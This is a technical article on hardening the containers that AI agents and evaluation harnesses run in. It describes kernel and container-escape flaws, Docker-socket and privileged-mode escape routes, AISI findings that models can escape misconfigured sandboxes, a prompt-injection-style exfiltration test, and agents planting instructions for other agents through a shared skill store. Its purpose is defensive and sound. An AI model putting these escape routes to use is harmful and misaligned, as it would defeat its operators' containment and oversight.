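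BuildKit has an unprotected mode that users must explicitly permit. According to *CVE-2026-61711 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a frontend could request a nonexistent mode, which BuildKit would treat as a request for an unprotected container and skip the permission check. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-61711* notes that the usual capability limits still applied, and advises using frontends only from trusted providers.

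An attacker needed a second flaw as well as this one to reach the host. Capability limits remained, but without seccomp the build could normally get around them by creating a user namespace. The build could also open an AF_ALG socket, because both of Docker's rules against it were gone. On a kernel without the Copy Fail fix, access to that socket was enough to reach the host.

An operator who has carefully restricted the agent's own container may overlook this route. If the agent can ask Docker to build a project, the build runs in a different container with its own settings.

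### The flaws against the settings

The Docker column describes a rootful engine with default settings, before the relevant fix. The next column describes the same setup with every capability dropped. "Unsettled" marks outcomes that neither the advisories nor the published tests establish.

| Flaw | What it needed | Default Docker | All capabilities dropped | Rootless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431 | An AF_ALG socket | Allowed it | No change | Podman: root was an ordinary host user, but containers sharing layers were exposed. Host root through altered files: unsettled |
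| CVE-2022-0185 | CAP_SYS_ADMIN in any user namespace | Seccomp blocked it | Seccomp blocked it | Docker: seccomp blocks it. Podman: unsettled |
| runc, CVE-2025-31133 | Custom mounts and root in the container | Escape possible, unless AppArmor was active and the attacker lacked CVE-2025-52881 | Unsettled | Blocked |
| runc, CVE-2025-52565 | Custom mounts and root in the container | Escape possible | Unsettled | Blocked |
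| runc, CVE-2025-52881 | Custom mounts | Escape possible | Unsettled | Most harmful writes blocked |
| `docker cp`, CVE-2026-41567 | A malicious program in the container and a compressed upload | Code ran as host root | No change, since the code had the daemon's capabilities | Docker: unsettled. Podman: does not use this daemon |
| `docker cp`, CVE-2026-41568 and CVE-2026-42306 | A mounted volume, a hostile process and a copy | Could create or overwrite host files | Unsettled | Docker: unsettled. Podman: does not use this daemon |
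| BuildKit, CVE-2026-61711 | An untrusted frontend | Build lost seccomp and AppArmor but kept capability limits | Unsettled | Unsettled |

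## How AI agent containers are configured and tested

Most developers accept the capabilities and seccomp rules that come with their agent tool, and these vary widely. OpenClaw, one of the four personal assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, runs commands directly on the host unless the user turns on its sandbox, which drops every capability. The example container for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds capabilities.

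### What agent tools ship

Anthropic's *Development containers* describes an example container for Claude Code, which an editor such as VS Code can start from files in the project. Claude Code runs as a non-root user, and the configuration adds CAP_NET_ADMIN and CAP_NET_RAW so that a script can set up a firewall inside the container. Docker grants CAP_NET_RAW by default but not CAP_NET_ADMIN, and Podman grants neither by default. WorkBuddy's example container for another coding agent, CodeBuddy Code, adds the same two capabilities, probably because its developers started from Anthropic's files. Claude Code needs neither capability, and Anthropic says users can leave them out and control the network another way.

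Claude Code can run without a permission prompt before each action, but not as root. This restriction is less useful under a rootless engine, where root in the container is already an ordinary user on the host.

OpenClaw's sandbox is much stricter when enabled. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the sandbox runs commands as user 1000 with no capabilities, no network and a read-only root filesystem. It limits the container to 256 processes and one gigabyte of memory. These defaults resemble the earlier strict configuration for a coding agent, except that OpenClaw cuts off the network and does not mount the agent's normal workspace.

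Users can easily overestimate what OpenClaw's sandbox covers. In "non-main" mode, OpenClaw confines group chats and other side sessions but leaves the agent's main session on the host. A separate setting for "elevated" tools lets chosen commands run outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that the gateway, the program that receives messages and runs the agent, always stays outside the sandbox.

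Pirch and colleagues tested four assistants at their recommended settings with five attacks that a sandbox should stop, such as changing the agent's own program files and collecting stored credentials. All five worked against OpenClaw, which had no sandbox by default. One worked against IronClaw, one against NemoClaw, and none against Nanobot, whose sandbox the researchers had turned on as its documentation advises. The results suggest that turning a sandbox on matters more than fine-tuning it, although the four programs differ in many other ways and the attacks targeted files and credentials rather than the kernel.

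NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox. According to NVIDIA, NemoClaw removes compilers and the network tool netcat from the image, makes the agent's home directory read-only apart from a few folders, and limits processes to 512. A personal assistant can work within these limits, but a coding agent usually needs a compiler.

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent that runs in a Docker container by default. OpenHands' *Docker Sandbox* recommends this setup. In an older version, the container's user could have the same ID as the host user, so that the agent didn't leave root-owned files in the project. OpenHands warns that the agent can delete files that the user has mounted.

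Evaluation harnesses, which run AI models through sets of test tasks, usually leave container security settings to whoever writes the task. In Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a task can include a Docker Compose file that sets the user, capabilities and seccomp profile for its containers. If the file sets none of these, Docker's defaults apply. Inspect can also run each command as a named user. AISI wrote in 2025 that its main worry was agents damaging infrastructure by accident, but that more capable models need more secure sandboxes.

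METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, runs Inspect tasks with a system called Hawk. By default, a task's containers have no internet access, and a task can be set to run in Kata Containers, which gives it a virtual machine. METR warns that its network guarantees do not automatically apply to other providers, so the same task can be less isolated elsewhere.

The table gives the settings and the date of the documentation. A dash marks an unknown setting.

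| Set-up | User | Capabilities | Seccomp | Docker socket | Rootless support | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code example | Non-root | Adds NET_ADMIN and NET_RAW | Engine's default | Not mounted | — | May 2026 |
| OpenClaw with its sandbox on | 1000 | Drops all | Engine's default or a custom file | Refuses to mount it | Can use Podman | September 2026 |
| OpenHands on a laptop | Can match the host user (older version) | — | — | Mounted in the standard set-up | — | January to July 2026 |
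| OpenHands Enterprise | Root mapped to an ordinary user | — | — | Host's socket not mounted | Uses user namespaces | July 2026 |
| Inspect with Docker Compose | Set by the task | Set by the task | Set by the task | Set by the task | — | 2025 |
| METR's Hawk | Set by the task | — | — | — | — | August 2026 |
| Kubernetes's OpenClaw example | 1000 | Drops all | — | — | — | June 2026 |

The Kubernetes example also turns on no-new-privileges and runs OpenClaw under gVisor, so most system calls never reach the host's kernel.

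### Why operators loosen the settings

An overly strict sandbox tends to produce errors that look like unrelated bugs. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists such failures for one agent set-up, including "address already in use" and "Cannot connect to Docker daemon". Each entry gives the cause and a specific setting to relax, with a one-line reason. This is worth copying because an operator who can't find the cause is likely to apply one of the broad fixes below.

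| What the agent needs | Broad fix | What the fix exposes | Narrower fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| To build container images | Privileged mode or the host's Docker socket | Usually root on the host | An engine inside a virtual machine |
| To run a browser | Chrome's `--no-sandbox` option | Everything in the container, to a malicious page | A separate browser container that allows namespaces |
| To run a tool with its own namespace sandbox | Removing the host's limits on user namespaces | More kernel code, to every program on the host | An exception for one program |
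| To debug programs | Turning seccomp off, or adding CAP_SYS_PTRACE | All the calls that the filter blocks, or other users' programs in the container | The default filter on Linux 4.8 or later |
| To limit its own network access | Adding CAP_NET_ADMIN | The kernel's network configuration code | Firewall rules outside the container |
| To install system packages | Root, a writable filesystem and a network | Files in mounted directories, and the network | Adding the packages to the image |

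Operators add CAP_NET_ADMIN to make the agent safer, because it lets the container set up a firewall that can stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's server. But in the 2018 replay study by Lin and colleagues, adding this capability raised the number of successful privilege escalations from 4 to 11.

While Claude Code runs as a non-root user, it can't use the capability that was granted to set up the firewall. If it became root, for example through sudo, it could use that capability to switch the firewall off. The no-new-privileges flag would prevent this, but it would also break a start-up script that relies on sudo.

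Enforcing network rules outside the agent's container avoids giving that container an extra capability. Hawk translates the network settings in a task's Compose file into rules for Cilium, a networking system for Kubernetes. On a laptop, a developer can put the agent on an internal Docker network with no route to the internet. A second container, connected to both that network and one with internet access, forwards only requests to approved sites. The agent cannot change these restrictions even as root in its own container.

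OpenClaw starts its optional browser with Chrome's sandbox off and offers no way to turn it on. Docker's default seccomp filter prevents the sandbox from running, and the looser browser profile described earlier could fix this. OpenClaw mistakenly attributes the problem to containers lacking the kernel features Chrome needs.

OpenClaw limits the damage by running the browser in a separate container on its own network. This separation is weaker by default because OpenClaw mounts the same extra host directories in the browser's container as in the agent's, unless the user gives the browser its own list. Setting the browser's list to empty removes these mounts without affecting the agent.

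Some agents include their own sandbox. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use a tool called bubblewrap to run commands in new namespaces. This can fail when OpenClaw runs Codex on an Ubuntu host that restricts user namespaces. OpenClaw recommends an AppArmor profile that exempts only the OpenClaw service, and mentions removing the restriction for the whole host only as a fallback.

The AppArmor exception does not change Docker's seccomp filter, so if Codex has to create namespaces inside a default Docker container, the operator must also allow this in the seccomp profile. That exposes the kernel code that flaws such as CVE-2022-0185 depended on. It may be better to turn off Codex's inner sandbox and rely on the container for isolation, provided that the agent's commands can be allowed to reach everything in the container.

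Installing packages in a container can require relaxing most of a strict configuration. OpenClaw's sample configuration includes a command that installs git, curl and jq with apt, but the default settings listed with it would make the command fail. According to OpenClaw, the command needs a network connection, a writable filesystem and the root user. Root would probably also need some capabilities restored. An image that already contains the three programs needs none of these changes.

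### Privileged mode and the Docker socket

Privileged mode grants a container every capability and turns off the default seccomp and LSM rules, so the finer settings have little left to limit. Running the agent as an ordinary user helps less than it appears to, because the agent gains all of root's power if it can become root. The container still has its own process list and can have a memory limit, but neither stops root from accessing the host's disks.

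A mounted Docker socket also defeats the settings, even when all of them stay in place. An agent running as an ordinary user, with no capabilities, a read-only filesystem and the default seccomp filter, can still send requests through the socket if it has permission to open the socket file. The filter allows the common system calls this requires and can't read what a request contains. The Docker daemon carries out the request outside the container, as root on the host, and can start another container in privileged mode. Mounting the socket read-only does not limit the requests a program can send through it.

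Docker's *Advanced configurations* warns that a mounted socket gives an agent root-level power over the system, and advises using it only with fully trusted code. An agent that reads web pages and downloads packages can rarely be limited to such code. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that advanced models, when asked to, can reliably escape from containers with common misconfigurations such as this one.

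In the standard OpenHands set-up, the application's container has the Docker socket and uses it to start a separate container for the agent. After users asked for a way to run OpenHands without the socket on security grounds, neubig (2026) documented one. The agent then runs as a process alongside the application and loses its separate sandbox. Without the socket, the host is better protected if someone takes over the application, but the agent can more easily reach the application's files and keys.

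OpenClaw blocks mounting the Docker socket in an agent's container. It follows symbolic links before checking, so a link with a harmless name does not bypass the rule. But the gateway needs the socket to start those containers, so a flaw in the gateway can still expose the host. This risk is realistic, since Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 CVE entries for OpenClaw in roughly its first six months, five of them critical. OpenClaw's set-up script can use a socket in another location, so an operator could probably limit the damage by pointing the script at a rootless Docker daemon's socket.

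An agent can build container images without privileged mode or access to the host's Docker socket. OpenHands says its Enterprise version runs unprivileged containers inside the agent's sandbox, with root mapped to an ordinary user, and adds a hardened runtime to isolate the sandbox from the host's kernel. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent a small virtual machine with a private Docker engine.

Docker overstates the case for that product when it claims that an agent isolated only by a container needs elevated privileges to build images. Buildah can build images inside a rootless Podman container, although this requires a looser seccomp filter than Docker's.

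### Sandlock, which confines single commands

A container normally applies one set of limits to everything an agent does. Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng presented in May 2026, can give each command its own limits and doesn't need root privileges, a container image or a container engine. It relies partly on Landlock, a Linux Security Module that lets an ordinary process restrict its own access to files and network ports.

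Sandlock sorts its rules by when it can decide them. It knows before a command starts which directories the command may read, so it leaves that rule to the kernel. It can't know in advance which server the command will contact, so a supervising process checks each attempt. Starting a command takes four steps:

1. Sandlock creates a child process, which waits.
2. The child applies the Landlock rules to itself.
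3. The child installs a seccomp filter that blocks some system calls and sends others to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor connects to the filter and lets the child start the command.

The supervisor must guard against the race described earlier, in which another thread changes data in memory after the supervisor checks it. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself on the command's behalf. It can't start a new program for the command this way, so if a policy requires inspecting the program's arguments, the supervisor first freezes every other thread and process that could change them. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call.

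Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until someone accepts or discards them, and it can connect commands that have different limits. For example, one command might read a private file without network access and pass a summary to another that has network access but can't open the file. Wang and Zheng point out that a hijacked first command could still put secrets in the summary, so the separation works only if the operator also controls what passes between the commands.

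In tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and the whole command took about 44 times as long under Docker as under Sandlock. At that rate, running 30 commands in a new Docker container each time would take about eight seconds, but most agents keep one container open for a whole session and so have that startup delay only once. Redis ran as fast under Sandlock as without it, and reached about 76% of that speed under Docker. Supervision raised the round-trip time for network messages from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a call to a language model takes.

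There is less evidence on security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file, contacting an unlisted server and exceeding a memory limit, and Sandlock enforced the policy every time. The checks show that the rules work in simple cases, but none involved an attacker trying to get around them. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, the company behind Sandlock. Python, Node, make and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, but Wang and Zheng left a wider compatibility study for later.

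Sandlock's seccomp filter allows any system call that it does not specifically block or supervise, whereas Docker's blocks any call that it does not specifically allow. A process under Sandlock alone may therefore be able to reach more kernel code than one in a default container. Sandlock does not run on kernels older than Linux 6.12. Its memory and process limits are weaker than control groups against a program that tries to exhaust the kernel's resources.

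Sandlock could be most useful inside a strict container, with the container limiting the whole session and Sandlock limiting each command. Sandlock does not need new namespaces, which Docker's filter would block. But Wang and Zheng did not test this combination, and Docker's filter might interfere with the supervisor.

### Red Hat's comparison of three set-ups

In July 2026, Red Hat compared three ways of protecting the same coding agent, OpenCode. All three ran on one OpenShift cluster with the same image, agent settings and language model:

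- One ran in a Kata virtual machine, which Red Hat sells as OpenShift sandboxed containers.
- One ran in NVIDIA's OpenShell on an ordinary container runtime. OpenShell combines Landlock, seccomp, no-new-privileges and a network proxy.
- One ran in OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

Red Hat tried two attacks on each. In the first, the agent's container tried to send its environment variables, which can include passwords and keys, to an unapproved server. Red Hat modelled this on an instruction planted in a code change, but ran the command directly instead of relying on the model to follow the instruction. This was reasonable because the test of the protection then didn't depend on the model's behaviour.

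The second attack was Copy Fail. Red Hat used it to change the cached copy of a harmless marker file, then started a new container from the same image on the same machine to see whether the change had spread. Red Hat cleared the machine's page cache between tests.

| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending environment variables to an unapproved server | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
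| Changing a file that another container reads | Failed | Succeeded | Failed |

The Kata virtual machine did not stop the first attack, because sending data over an open network is normal behaviour for a program. OpenShell's proxy blocked the request because it allowed connections only to the language model's server. The second attack needed no network and used a flaw in the kernel that OpenShell's protections relied on, whereas under Kata the container had no access to the host's page cache.

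Red Hat concludes that an agent needs both kinds of protection. This is technically sound, but the comparison was almost certain to lead to that conclusion because it used only two attacks, each matching the strength of one product and the weakness of the other. Red Hat also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells OpenShift and promotes using it with OpenShell.

The comparison also omits simpler alternatives. An ordinary network policy of the kind METR uses could have blocked the first attack without OpenShell. A patched kernel would have stopped the second, and Red Hat had begun releasing fixes in early May. Copy Fail is still a fair stand-in for an unknown flaw, which would have no patch.

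Red Hat also argues that OpenShell can't block the AF_ALG sockets that Copy Fail needs, because this would break encryption libraries. The failures after Docker's own fix suggest otherwise, since they came from blocking `socketcall`, not AF_ALG. A seccomp rule against AF_ALG would probably have stopped the published exploit in the OpenShell test.

The successful attack changed a file that another container could see, but it did not give the attacker control of the host, so Red Hat's label, "host compromised", overstates the result. The result is still serious for anyone who runs many agents from one image.

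### What container settings do not cover

Even perfect capability settings and seccomp rules would not have stopped Red Hat's first attack, because it used only ordinary network calls. A list of approved sites helps, but Wang and Zheng note that an attacker may be able to receive data through a service on the list. Sandlock can restrict each web request by method, host and path, but for encrypted traffic the operator has to make the agent's programs trust a special certificate.

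The University of Cambridge advises its developers to start Docker Sandboxes with a profile that allows common development services and blocks everything else. Each project then lists the extra sites it needs in a file stored with the code. This keeps the list short and lets colleagues review changes to it.

Credentials are a separate problem, because the agent may need them to do its job. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code runs without permission prompts, its container does not stop a malicious project from stealing anything inside it, including Claude Code's own login. It recommends tokens that expire quickly or work for only one repository, and advises against mounting SSH keys or cloud credentials. Developers often keep the login in a storage volume so that it survives a rebuild. If several projects share that volume, a malicious one can steal the shared login, so Anthropic's example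 gives each project its own volume.

Docker Sandboxes keeps some credentials outside the virtual machine. According to the University of Cambridge, when a user signs in to Claude from inside a sandbox, the session token stays on the host. But if the user is running an SSH agent, a program that holds SSH keys and signs login requests with them, Docker passes the SSH agent's socket into the sandbox. The AI agent can't copy the keys through this socket, but it may be able to log in to other machines as the user while the connection is open.

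The third gap is the project's files. A coding agent has to change them, and the developer's programs on the host later act on those changes. A build script, a Git hook or an editor's settings file can contain commands, which then run outside the container with all the developer's permissions. This can happen without the agent breaking any kernel rule. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) warned about host programs that read a coding agent's output.

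Docker Sandboxes mounts the project with write access by default, but its "clone" mode reduces this risk by mounting the project read-only and giving the agent a private copy. The developer can then inspect the agent's changes before bringing them into the project. Supported agents also share a writable store of skills on the host unless the user opts out, so one agent could plant instructions that another agent later reads. Opting out is sensible for any agent that works on untrusted code.

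### Containers against separate kernels

A container's settings limit how much of the host's kernel an agent can reach, but the agent can always reach some of it. gVisor and virtual machines put another kernel between the agent and the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel would give the agent control of only the sandbox, so to take over the host it would usually need a flaw in gVisor or in the software that runs the virtual machine. In Red Hat's test, this separation protected other containers from Copy Fail without anyone having to know about AF_ALG sockets in advance.

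A separate kernel also removes much of the tradeoff between safety and convenience. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent can use sudo, install packages and start containers, because its root user controls only the virtual machine. The sandbox's private Docker engine is not connected to the host's. Under an ordinary rootful engine, giving the agent the same freedom would require loosening the container's restrictions or mounting the Docker socket.

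Rough figures from Wang and Zheng give start-up times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine system, 200 for gVisor and 300 for rootless Docker, so start-up time is not a strong reason to avoid Firecracker or gVisor. However, a virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel and a host that supports hardware virtualisation, which some rented cloud machines do not offer. gVisor can run without hardware virtualisation, but it slows down programs that make many system calls, such as build tools.

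gVisor also doesn't support everything that Linux does. Meridian Labs documents a way to run Inspect tasks on Modal, a cloud service that uses gVisor. gVisor restricts the low-level network operations that Docker uses to connect containers, so a task with several containers fails with an error. An evaluation that simulates a small company network, for example, would need another provider or a virtual machine.

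Dinaburg (2026) found in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that virtual machines can also fail to contain a capable AI agent. A virtual machine's kernel therefore needs updates as promptly as a container host does, and the virtual machine should not hold credentials the agent doesn't need.

Container restrictions such as dropped capabilities remain useful even when the container runs on a separate kernel. The Kubernetes example for OpenClaw runs under gVisor and still drops every capability and uses a non-root user. If an attacker takes control of the agent, these settings make it harder to alter the rest of the sandbox or exploit a gVisor flaw that requires root. Keeping them has almost no downside unless the agent has to install system packages or run its own containers.
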